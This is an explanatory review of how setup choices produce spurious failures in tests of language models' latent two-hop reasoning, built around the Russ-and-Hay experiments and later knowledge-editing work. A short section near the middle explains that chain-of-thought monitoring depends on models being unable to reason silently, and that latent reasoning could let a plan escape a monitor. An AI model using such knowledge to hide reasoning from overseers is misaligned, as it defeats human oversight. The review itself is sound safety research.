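# When language models fail reasoning tests because of how the test was set up

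## What it means for a reasoning test to fail for the wrong reason

A language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time, can fail a reasoning test for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. The experimenters may have taught it the necessary facts in an odd way, chosen a very small model, or cut off its reply before it reached the answer. Such a result is a *spurious failure*, a failure caused by the experimental setup rather than by a lack of the ability being tested.

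The term comes from Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), whose *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* gives a clear example. They taught several models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recite each fact perfectly, but when they had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born immediately, without writing out any steps, they did no better than chance. In another experiment, the team taught a model only one of the two facts it needed, for instance that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala. Its ordinary training had already taught it who created Scala. This time the model answered about a fifth of the combined questions correctly, well above chance. Anyone who had seen only the first experiment would have concluded that language models cannot combine separately learned facts unless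 they write out the step between them.

### How training differs from an experiment

*Pretraining* is the first and largest of several stages in training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models at a given date. The model processes a vast and varied corpus of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the aim as maximising the average over the corpus of Σ log P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), where xₜ is the token at position t and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it. The formula contains no term for facts or reasoning, and a model learns both because they help it predict text. A well-known fact appears many times in the corpus, in different wordings and contexts.

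*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the usual supervised form, the dataset pairs instructions with good responses, and the model learns to give those responses a high probability. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes next, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score, such as reaching the right result in a maths problem.

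*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that the company places about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Fine-tuning alone can require a lot of data. The supervised stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training after pretraining, uses 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens across six areas, from general chat to coding.

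A typical laboratory experiment on reasoning is far smaller. The experimenters take a model of modest size, fine-tune it on a few hundred facts written in one sentence pattern, and require answers in a fixed format. Some train a tiny model from scratch on examples only three tokens long. Balesni and colleagues included GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024, and reworded every question and answer 30 times. But their main dataset still held only 693 invented chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and its 68,580 training examples are less than one per cent of the number in *Rufus-Air*.

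An advantage of small experiments is that researchers know exactly what the model has learned from them. But it is a problem to treat a finding about 693 invented marriages as a finding about language models in general.

### With and without a chain of thought

Experimenters often require a model to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Such written reasoning is called *chain of thought* (CoT), and a test that forbids it is a *no-CoT* test. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute each new token in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. When a model uses CoT, each step it writes becomes input for later passes. In a no-CoT test, any reasoning the model does is *latent reasoning*, which takes place in the network's internal activations and leaves no written steps.

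The prompts for the two conditions can be almost identical. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, one version told the model to answer "step by step", and a good reply was that Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in Showing. The other version told it to give the answer "without any other text before or after", and a good reply was the single word "Showing". Developers also build this difference into their products. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two assistants made from the same base model and the same mix of data. One replies directly, and the other writes a chain of thought first.

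The models that scored at chance on the question about Russ's spouse did well on the same kind of question once they could write out the middle step. A failure without chain of thought is therefore evidence only about latent reasoning.

### Why guarding against one error invites the other

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason, by using memorised answers or shortcuts instead of the ability being tested. This is a *spurious success*. For example, a model could answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" by combining two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. But if Ono's name often appeared near the song's title in the pretraining data, the model could answer correctly without identifying Lennon as the performer. Researchers can't easily rule this out, because it is notoriously hard to search an entire pretraining corpus for every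 document that reveals the answer.

Invented facts rule out the possibility that a model simply remembered the answer. No document in the corpus mentions Russ and Hay, so a model that names the right city must have combined the two facts. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the model knows Hay only from a few dozen template sentences seen late in training, whereas it knows Lennon from a wide variety of text. The model may be unable to combine facts, or it may have failed because of the unusual way it learned them. With real facts, failures tend to be easier to interpret than successes. A model that knows both facts from ordinary training and still can't combine them has failed under natural conditions, while a model that answers correctly may simply have remembered the answer.

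Researchers disagree about how unnatural fine-tuned facts are. Balesni and colleagues defend their method partly by pointing to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model that has learned "A is B" to fail on "B is A". Earlier studies found it both in models that learned facts in pretraining and in models that learned them by fine-tuning, which suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are stored in similar ways. This is a fair reason not to dismiss every fine-tuning experiment, but one shared weakness is thin evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are alike in all other respects. The mixed design, which combines one invented fact with one real one, is a better answer. It still rules out memorisation, since no text links the invented person to the creator of Scala, and the model learned the real fact in pretraining.

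### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals faced this difficulty long before anyone tested a language model. They use a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 between *competence*, which is what a system knows or is able to do, and *performance*, which is what it does under the constraints of a particular occasion. For example, a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

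In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish performance from competence, as researchers who study infants learned to do. Babies drop their toys without concern, which could mean that they don't know unsupported objects fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, which don't require using their hands, the infants stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air, as though something had gone wrong. Fair testing can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This strengthened the conclusion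 that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, because his vocal tract could not explain the failure.

Firestone found both outcomes among machines. Image-recognition networks, shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, tended to answer "elephant", and some researchers took this to be a deep difference from human vision. Geirhos and colleagues then trained such networks on images in which texture no longer indicated the category, and the networks began to classify by shape. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People need six examples for one version of the problem, but the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone found that the images, the answer options and the limits of human eyesight could not explain the gap, and accepted the failure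 as real for networks of that design.

In the example of the elephant-skinned cat, retraining the network showed what networks of its kind can learn, but not what the original network already knew. Infants don't learn about gravity from the puppet shows used to test them, whereas a network does learn something from a new training set. Studies of language models can easily confuse prior knowledge with new learning, because fine-tuning can either bring out an ability the model already has or teach it a new one.

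*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two ways of underrating a language model. The first, called auxiliary oversight, is to ignore side factors that lower a model's score even though it has the competence being tested. The second is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because people would solve it differently. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output limits among the side factors. It gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether one can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model fresh from pretraining may be unable to reply in the form the test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right continuation. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites experiments by Hu and Frank, who showed that incidental demands of a task can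 mask what a model is able to do.

If pushed too far, this distinction would excuse every failure by every model, since one can always imagine an easier test. Nim, too, might have learned to sign under more accommodating conditions. Firestone replies that each fair test a system fails leaves fewer superficial explanations for its failure. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "underinterpretation" for the opposite mistake, in which researchers blame the prompt for a limit of the model and keep looking for an improvement that may never come.

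### What a failed test can establish

Researchers use failed tests to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a particular model failed a particular test. A stronger claim is that models of its kind cannot do the task, and the strongest is that no training would enable them to do it. Much confusion comes from using evidence for the weakest claim to support the other two.

If the scoring was sound, the results show that a particular model failed a particular test. Even researchers who put great weight on failures may conclude no more than that. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), which concerns neural networks as models of human cognition, argues that failures are more informative than successes because networks so readily exploit shortcuts. Yet it limits a negative result to "this particular model, in this particular learning setting" and grants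 that a related model might do better. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues the opposite, that good results on well-designed tests are much more reliable than bad ones, though it allows that some failures, such as those with negation at the time, pointed to systematic weaknesses. The first paper is concerned with spurious successes and the second with spurious failures, but both make the value of a result depend on the quality of the test.

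To show that a whole kind of model cannot do something, researchers have to test several models of that kind, including the most capable, and vary the setup. They have often not done this. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gives an example. In 2017, Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading-comprehension test to mislead the systems of the day but not people, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, which cut the error rate in half, but a prize-winning 2020 paper still cited the old result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also drew ten papers at random from a 2021 conference track on the analysis of pretrained models, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019.

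Argyle and colleagues list four possible causes of a failure. The task may be beyond any language model, or only beyond the one in use. The model may be capable of the task, but training meant to make it safe and helpful leads it to refuse or distort the answer. Or the researcher may not have found a prompt that works. They use "overinterpretation" to mean mistaking a cause low on this list for one at the top. Even with care, it is hard to tell which tasks belong in the top category. In April 2025, their examples of tasks beyond current models included counting the letter R in "strawberry", which today's models do without trouble.

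The claim that no training would help needs an argument about the architecture, and a few such arguments exist. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can handle however long the input grows. Balesni and colleagues doubt that this limit matters much in practice for models with more than a hundred layers. It does not rule out answering the question about Russ's spouse, which takes two successive look-ups. Experiments cannot prove that no training would help, because untried training might still work, but a single well-controlled success would disprove it.

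### Why this matters for oversight

One proposal for keeping AI systems under control is to read their chains of thought and look for signs of harmful intent. This works best if models cannot do much reasoning silently. If a model could not combine even two facts without writing down the step between them, it would have to write out any complicated plan, and a monitor could find it. Taken alone, the tests with two invented facts seem to show that models have this limit, but the mixed test, in which models answered one question in five correctly, weakens that evidence. A spurious failure can lead people to trust a safeguard that depends on a weakness the model does not have. Bowman made the more general argument in 2021 that researchers who understate what systems can do leave everyone less prepared for the harm that capable systems might cause. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing the safeguard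 directly by giving models harmful tasks and measuring whether a second model that reads their reasoning catches them.

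## Two invented facts a model cannot combine

Balesni, Korbak and Evans first published the experiment with Russ and Hay in November 2024, in *The Two-Hop Curse*. They reported that models could not combine two separately learned facts without writing out the middle step. They inferred that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning", a much stronger conclusion than they drew later. A *two-hop question* needs two facts, and each look-up is a hop. The *bridge entity* is the item that links the facts, which the question does not name. For the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the bridge entity is Hay.

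The researchers also tested nine leading models on real-world facts. Without a chain of thought, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the categories. The researchers tried twice to fix the failure by intervening inside a model, but neither attempt helped. They compared the failure to the reversal curse and suggested that it, too, might reflect a fundamental limit.

In the 2025 version, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the team kept the original result but withdrew the general conclusion. Models had passed the added experiment, which mixes one invented fact with one real one. The team described language models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. They also extended the tests on real-world facts to 19 models but moved these tests to an appendix, because models might have answered correctly from memory.

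### 693 invented chains

The team wanted every name in the chains of person, spouse and birthplace to be a single token, so many of the names are ordinary English words. For instance, a person named Just is married to Knight, who was born in Crystal.

The team used 450 of the 693 chains as "demonstrated" chains and held out the other 243 for the test. They wrote four question-and-answer pairs for each chain, two for the single facts and two for the two-hop question, one with a chain of thought in the answer and one without. The training data contained all four pairs for the demonstrated chains, so that a model could learn how to answer two-hop questions in general, but only the two single-fact pairs for the held-out chains. Each pair had 30 wordings, so the demonstrated chains supplied 450 × 4 × 30 = 54,000 training examples and the held-out chains 243 × 2 × 30 = 14,580, for a total of 68,580.

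The team fine-tuned four models on this data: the open models Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the middle step, though GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service caused this gap, because other researchers had found that it taught GPT-4o new knowledge less well. When the models had to answer immediately, without writing out the middle step, none did better than chance.

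Accuracy can miss a weak ability to combine facts. If every held-out chain ends in a different city, a random guess is right about once in 243 tries, and a model with this weak ability could easily score zero too. The team therefore also measured the *loss* on the correct answer, which is −log P(answer), where P is the probability the model gives it. If a model made Showing even slightly more likely when the question was about Russ, its loss would fall, whether or not Showing became its top choice.

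A model can lower its loss just by learning which words are cities in the story. To check for this, the team also measured the loss with the correct answers shuffled among the test questions. A model that knows only the list of cities should do equally well on the real and the shuffled answers. For Llama and Qwen, the two models on which the team could make this measurement, the two losses stayed almost identical throughout training, so nothing suggested that the models connected Russ with Showing.

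The good results with a chain of thought serve as a positive control, a version of the test that a model should pass if the test itself works. They show that the models knew the facts and understood the questions. The team also trained Llama on different mixtures of data. When they left out the worked examples of chain of thought, its accuracy with a chain of thought fell sharply. Its performance without one was at chance for every mixture.

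### Storing the facts in the right order

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning stored the facts in the wrong layers. Earlier research suggests that a transformer keeps each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. To answer the question about Russ's spouse in one pass, the model has to look up Hay in one layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace.

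This alone does not explain why the models' accuracy was at chance. If training spread the facts evenly over the layers, the marriage would come before the birthplace in about half of the chains, so the model should answer about 50 per cent of the questions correctly. Extra copies of the facts would raise that figure. With two copies of each, the look-up would fail only if both copies of the birthplace came before both copies of the marriage, which is one of six equally likely orders, so the model should succeed five times in six.

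The calculation assumes that the facts are scattered independently across layers. If fine-tuning put every invented fact into the same few layers, the order could be wrong nearly every time. The team therefore ran a direct test on Llama, which has 32 layers. They first taught it the marriages while allowing only layers 0 to 12 to change, then the birthplaces while allowing only layers 12 to 24 to change. Finally, they trained all layers on the two-hop questions. They went through the three stages twice to keep the model from forgetting the early material. The loss on two-hop questions without a chain of thought fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

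The second intervention was meant to make the model identify the bridge. Ordinary training rewards a model for the right final answer and is indifferent to how the model arrives at it. The team added a term to the training objective:

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

Here L_LM is the usual loss on the text, L_aux measures how poorly the activations in layer 10 represent the bridge, and c sets the weight of the added term. The experiments used two versions of L_aux, both applied at the last token of the words that describe the bridge. The *logit lens* version converts the activations into probabilities for the next token, as the model's final layer would, and penalises a low probability for the bridge's name. The *embed lens* version rewards similarity between the activations and the vector that represents the bridge's name in the model's input.

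Neither version raised accuracy when the model answered without a chain of thought. The model learned to represent the right bridge for the questions in its training data, but not for new questions, where the logit lens loss was around 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the right name. So the experiment never reached the intended state, in which the model has identified Hay and only has to look up the birthplace. The added term also didn't encourage that look-up. The team considered an objective that would, but it requires second-order gradients (derivatives of derivatives), which are hard to compute when training is spread over many processors.

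### Facts that appear together

The same models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document or prompt. In one version, each training document stated both facts of a chain in order, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. In another, the team did no fine-tuning, but put the facts from eleven chains into the prompt in random order and asked about one of the chains. Llama's accuracy without a chain of thought rose above zero in both cases.

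The version with the facts in the prompt is easier to explain than the one with shared training documents. The model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, can reach both facts at once, so the model does not have to retrieve anything from its parameters. When the facts share a training document, a model that learns to predict the next token also learns that "Showing" tends to follow "Russ", and it could then answer correctly without using Hay.

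The team had tried making the shared documents less tidy. Adding remarks about Russ's height and his love of bouldering made little difference. When they put facts about three other chains between the two relevant facts, accuracy fell to about 5 per cent. With ten other chains, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

When Balesni and colleagues presented the 2025 paper on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that these results don't rule out association. A document with three extra chains mentions four cities. A model that remembered only which names and cities had appeared together could pick one of the four at random and be right 25 per cent of the time. Even if it remembered the documents poorly, it would score above zero and have a loss better than chance. The commenter suggested comparing the model's accuracy with that of a random choice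 among the cities in the document. One of the authors agreed, wrote that the same-document results probably do not count as true reasoning, and wished the team had included the comparison.

The commenter then repeated the experiment with three extra chains. One run, started from a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), reached about 25 per cent, which made the commenter much more confident that the model was reasoning. But a model that remembered every document perfectly and guessed among the four cities in the right one would also score 25 per cent. The commenter also proposed the better comparison of counting how often the model names a wrong city from the right document. If it were only guessing, each of the three wrong cities would turn up as often as the right one. The commenter gave only the overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model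 was reasoning or guessing. The rerun does show how much the result depends on the seed. The authors replied that the variance is high and that their own figures are averages over three seeds.

### One invented fact and one real one

The experiment that changed Balesni and colleagues' conclusion builds on a design by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024). In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, they trained models on invented facts that connect to facts the models had already learned. Balesni and colleagues call this kind of setup *semi-synthetic*.

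Feng and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. In one dataset, the model learned that 20 fictional people each live in a different real city, then had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in one person's city. If that person lives in Tokyo, the first hop, from the person to Tokyo, is the invented fact, and the second hop, from Tokyo to Japanese, is a fact from pretraining. In the other dataset, the invented fact comes second. For example, the model learned that a fictional person is the mayor of London, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge.

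They ranked all 20 options by the probability the model gave each one, and scored the model by the position of the right answer. A score of 0 means the right answer always came first, and random ranking gives 9.5. They also repeated the training with some layers frozen, so the model could store the new facts only in the remaining layers.

| Layers frozen during training | Invented fact is the first hop | Invented fact is the second hop |
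|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no new facts learned) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

With no layers frozen, the model combined invented and real facts in either order, and did so perfectly when the invented fact came first. More surprisingly, in the two middle rows the model could still recite every new fact without error but was poor at using it in one of the two positions. A new fact worked as a first hop only if the early and middle layers could store it, and as a second hop only if the late layers could.

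This casts some doubt on the attempt by Balesni and colleagues to store facts in the right order. They confined the birthplaces, which serve as the second hop, to layers 12 to 24. In OLMo-7b, facts that training kept out of the last eight layers were of little use as a second hop. The intervention may therefore have put the facts in the right order but in the wrong layers. This is only a possibility, because Llama is a different model, though it has the same number of layers.

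Feng and colleagues also found that success depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. OLMo-7b learned the facts and could combine them at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but at 10⁻⁵ it was much worse at combining them, even though it appeared to learn them just as well. Three other models of similar size, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, showed weaker effects that depended even more on such settings. A researcher who tried only the higher rate and checked that OLMo-7b knew the facts could easily have reported that it could not reason with them.

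Balesni and colleagues tested only the arrangement in which the invented fact comes first, but they covered a wider range of topics. They wrote 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that link fictional people to real things of one kind, such as countries or programming languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct separately on each dataset, using three seeds per dataset, and asked 63 types of two-hop question. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and a question might be when that language was released or who created it.

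The model recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts. It correctly answered about 65 per cent of direct questions about the real facts, such as who created Scala. On two-hop questions without a chain of thought, it was right about 20 per cent of the time, and its loss was much lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones.

The 20 per cent should be judged against the score the model could have reached with the facts it knew. A model that does not know who created Scala cannot name the creator of Nadia's favourite language, except by luck. The model knew about 99 per cent of the first facts and 65 per cent of the second, so perfect combination would have scored at most roughly 0.99 × 0.65, or 64 per cent. By that measure, it combined the facts a little under a third of the time. This ceiling is rough because it averages over question types on which accuracy varied widely, and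 because some of the right answers may be lucky guesses, which are easier when a question has few plausible answers. The team's tests on real-world facts used a stricter method, counting only questions for which a model had answered both single-fact questions correctly.

The authors argue that no shortcut could produce a result above chance in this experiment. That may be slightly too strong, since one of their examples gives Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But nothing in her name suggests Scala, and it is hard to see how the model could beat chance on questions of that kind without combining the two facts.

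The training settings also differed between the experiments. The mixed one used a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, a thirteenth of the rate for Llama in the original. It made 20 passes through the data instead of one and used only one wording of each fact. In preliminary experiments, the team found that none of these differences explained the gap, including the learning rate, which the findings of Feng and colleagues would suggest as a cause.

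### How much of the failure was spurious

The original result was a spurious failure if taken as evidence that language models cannot reason silently, because one of the same models later did so under better conditions. It is much stronger evidence about facts learned by fine-tuning, because it appeared in four models from three developers, and accuracy and loss both supported the same conclusion.

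Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model may seem limited only because the experiment bears little resemblance to the way developers train frontier models. This is hard to reconcile with their defence of fine-tuning in the same paper, where they argue that models represent facts from fine-tuning and from pretraining in similar ways. If that is right, the failure should be some evidence about ordinary knowledge too. Otherwise, the defence fails and the mixed experiment becomes harder to explain, because there the model could at least sometimes use a fine-tuned fact as the first hop. They call the success of the mixed setup surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

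The model's familiarity with the bridge may partly explain the difference. In both successful semi-synthetic designs, the bridge is something the model knew well before the experiment, such as Scala or Tokyo. In the original experiment it is Hay, whom the model has seen in only two facts. The semi-synthetic designs therefore replace an invented fact with a real one and also replace an obscure bridge with a familiar one. A LessWrong commenter similarly suggested that a model may not form a usable concept of something it has seen in only two connections, and one of the authors found this plausible.

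The team also acknowledge that they did not test how the ratio of two-hop to single facts affects the result. Earlier work on small transformers had found that this ratio helps determine whether a model learns to combine facts or merely memorises the answers. In the main dataset, each bridge belongs to a single chain, and the training data covers 1,386 single facts but demonstrates only 450 combinations, about one for every three facts. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) used ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question when they trained very small transformers from scratch (*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*). Yao, Du and colleagues also found that small models can learn to combine facts silently if they have enough training data (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*). Balesni and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether ordinary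 pretraining data has a favourable ratio. This is a fair defence of their setup's realism, but a different mixture might still have produced a different result.

The results of Johnston and colleagues also suggest why adding more single facts alone might not have helped. Their models could answer a new two-hop question only if other two-hop questions in training had already used the first fact as a first hop and the second fact as a second hop. The held-out chains about Russ and others like him fail this condition because their facts appear in training only on their own. But the condition cannot fully explain how larger models behave. In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author of that study noted that Llama could use Nadia's love of Scala, even though that fact also appeared only on its own.

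Another experiment by Feng and colleagues comes close to the missing test, with two invented links and a familiar bridge. They assigned an animal to each of 20 real cities, so that anyone connected with Tokyo, for example, was also connected with the tiger. The model learned the city and the animal for 80 fictional people, an average of four per city, and then learned only the cities of 20 new people. It could infer the new people's animals, and did so much better if it had learned the original people's cities before or alongside their animals than if it had learned the animals first. No sentence stated which animal belonged to which city, so the model had to learn that link from the combined examples. This task differs from the one with Russ and Hay, but it shows that a model can use two invented links together when the bridge is familiar and recurs across examples.

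Some researchers thought the team had retreated too far. A commenter on LessWrong argued that results like the reversal curse are valuable because they show how models learn differently from people, and that one messy outcome is no reason to stop looking for more. One author conceded that the team had expected to find something like the reversal curse and might have "over-updated a bit". The commenter has a point, because a person who learned that Russ is married to Hay, and on another day that Hay was born in Showing, could usually say where Russ's spouse was born. The four models could not, even though they had learned both facts perfectly. This matters to anyone who uses fine-tuning to add new knowledge to a model of this kind.

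In the same discussion, the researchers agreed that latent two-hop reasoning is unreliable, and cited their own 20 per cent. A later paper, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 per cent on two-hop questions about real-world facts, against 9.7 per cent for the much older GPT-4. Others have tried to explain why models fail to combine some facts. Lin, Chen and Xu, in *Identity Bridge*, got models to combine facts by adding a simple identity task to their training. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can use in further inferences, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall.

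## Why facts learned by fine-tuning are hard to combine

A model can memorise a fact and still be unable to answer a one-step question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of those people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models memorised the biographies almost perfectly but could answer hardly any questions about the other half. Rewording the biographies during pretraining helped, but making the model much larger and showing it each person 1,350 times did not.

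Balesni and colleagues had already taken this precaution, so the failure with Russ and Hay needs a further explanation.

### Learned as an output, needed as an input

In their 2025 paper, Balesni and colleagues conjectured that facts learned by fine-tuning are hard to combine because the internal state that makes a model produce a name may not resemble the state that arises when it reads that name. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, training raises the probability of "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is already in the text, and the model learns to get from that input to "Showing". To answer a two-hop question without a chain of thought, the model must use the result of the first look-up directly as the starting point of the second. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model reads the name it has just written.

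The team presented this as speculation. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested a version of it in *knowledge editing*, the practice of changing individual facts in a trained model. One edit made the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of the country where she holds citizenship, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia". Another edit moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, but the model still gave Rome as the capital of the country gelato came from. In between 25 and 56 per cent of the wrong answers, the model named the bridge, such as Latvia, instead of using it to find the answer.

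Standard scores for knowledge editing can hide this failure. In Shi's main test on MQuAKE, a common benchmark, 241 of the 300 two-hop cases for the model Qwen2.5-7B ended in a newly taught fact, so the right answer was a word that fine-tuning had just trained the model to produce. Fine-tuned models got 81 to 89 per cent of such questions right, which raised their overall score to about 70 per cent. Shi separated out 213 questions in which the new fact came first and the answer was something the model already knew about the new entity. Fine-tuned models scored 30 per cent on these, although they recalled the new facts at least 97 per cent of the time and had known 86 to 91 per cent of the second facts before the edit.

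### Following the bridge through the layers

Shi first looked for the layers in which a model uses the bridge. The prompt contained a description, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by a name, and then asked about that country. At the last word of the description, Shi replaced the model's internal state in a single layer with the state the same model produces when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". This technique, called *patching*, shows whether later layers can use a given internal state.

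In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, patching at any layer between 2 and 10 raised accuracy from 6 per cent to as much as 20 per cent, compared with 34 per cent when the prompt named the country. All three figures are low because Shi did not check whether the model knew the second facts. The benefit faded at later layers, so an entity that first appears there appears too late to help much.

Shi tested where the model stops using the bridge by preventing later words in the question from drawing on it, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all higher ones. When the block started at layer 24, 99 per cent of the previously correct answers stayed correct, so the model had finished using the bridge by then. Blocking from the early layers removed only 40 to 48 per cent of correct answers across the three models tested. Many correct answers about real facts therefore did not depend on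 the state at the bridge position. The models may have memorised some of these answers or reached them another way.

Shi then measured how fine-tuning changes the model's state at the bridge. The measure is the squared distance between that state and the model's state when it reads the new entity's name, divided by the squared size of the second state. At layer 24, this distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning. The model had learned to give the new country when asked directly, but its state at the bridge was no closer to that country than before. That state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38 per cent of questions.

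As a causal test, Shi patched the fine-tuned models, replacing only the state at the bridge with the model's state on reading the new entity. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the 213 questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on how Shi had trained it, to 54 or 55 per cent. The unedited model scored slightly lower, at 51 per cent, on the same chains with its original facts. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. So the fine-tuned model could still perform the second look-up when it had a usable bridge.

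### Training the bridge directly

If this diagnosis is right, training should be able to repair the bridge. Shi's method, called LEGIBLE, adds a term to the usual training loss:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

Here d is a description of the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and o is the new entity, Latvia. The vector h(d) is the edited model's state at the end of the description, and e(o) is the original model's state at "Latvia" in a neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the model finishes using the bridge, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. Minimising L_read makes the description produce the same state as the name. A second term, L_keep, keeps the states for three other people from changing, so that the edit does not make the model treat everyone as Latvian. The full objective is L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep), where L_LM is the usual loss and w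 is 3. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

| Accuracy on two-hop questions with a new first fact | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the model's original facts | After fine-tuning with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 61% | 78% |

The scoring was lenient because it accepted the right answer anywhere in a short reply and counted a question as correct if the model got either of two versions right. Under a stricter rule, which rejected replies that also named the bridge or the old answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15, 35 and 50 per cent, and the order stayed the same.

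Shi also compared different targets for the bridge, with everything else held fixed. Pulling it towards the vector that makes the model produce the entity's name gave 22 or 23 per cent, and pulling it towards the raw input vector for the name gave 25 to 27 per cent. Both targets resemble those of the two auxiliary losses that Balesni and colleagues had tried without success. The result supports their conjecture but refines it. The second look-up needs the state that the model builds up over many layers after reading the input word, not just the word itself.

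Shi also reran the mixed experiment, in which fictional people are linked to real things. Llama scored 17 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 49 per cent with LEGIBLE. The ceiling was 67 per cent, its score when the question named the real thing. But Llama already got 8 per cent right before learning anything about the fictional people, presumably by guessing, so roughly half of its score after ordinary fine-tuning may be luck. Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 9 per cent before learning about them to 11 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's improvement over 1,380 questions is still too large to dismiss, but the headline figure of 20 per cent overstates how much silent reasoning ordinary fine-tuning produced.

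### Pretrained facts have a milder form of the problem

Oddly, a model can combine newly taught facts more often than those it learned in pretraining. This could be partly because each edit changes the bridge, so the two scores depend on different second facts. Shi therefore retaught Qwen2.5-7B facts it already knew, which kept every bridge and answer the same. Accuracy rose from 54 to 67 per cent with LEGIBLE but fell to 46 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences. The model had gained no information, so its pretrained facts must have been stored in a form that was not ideal for combining them.

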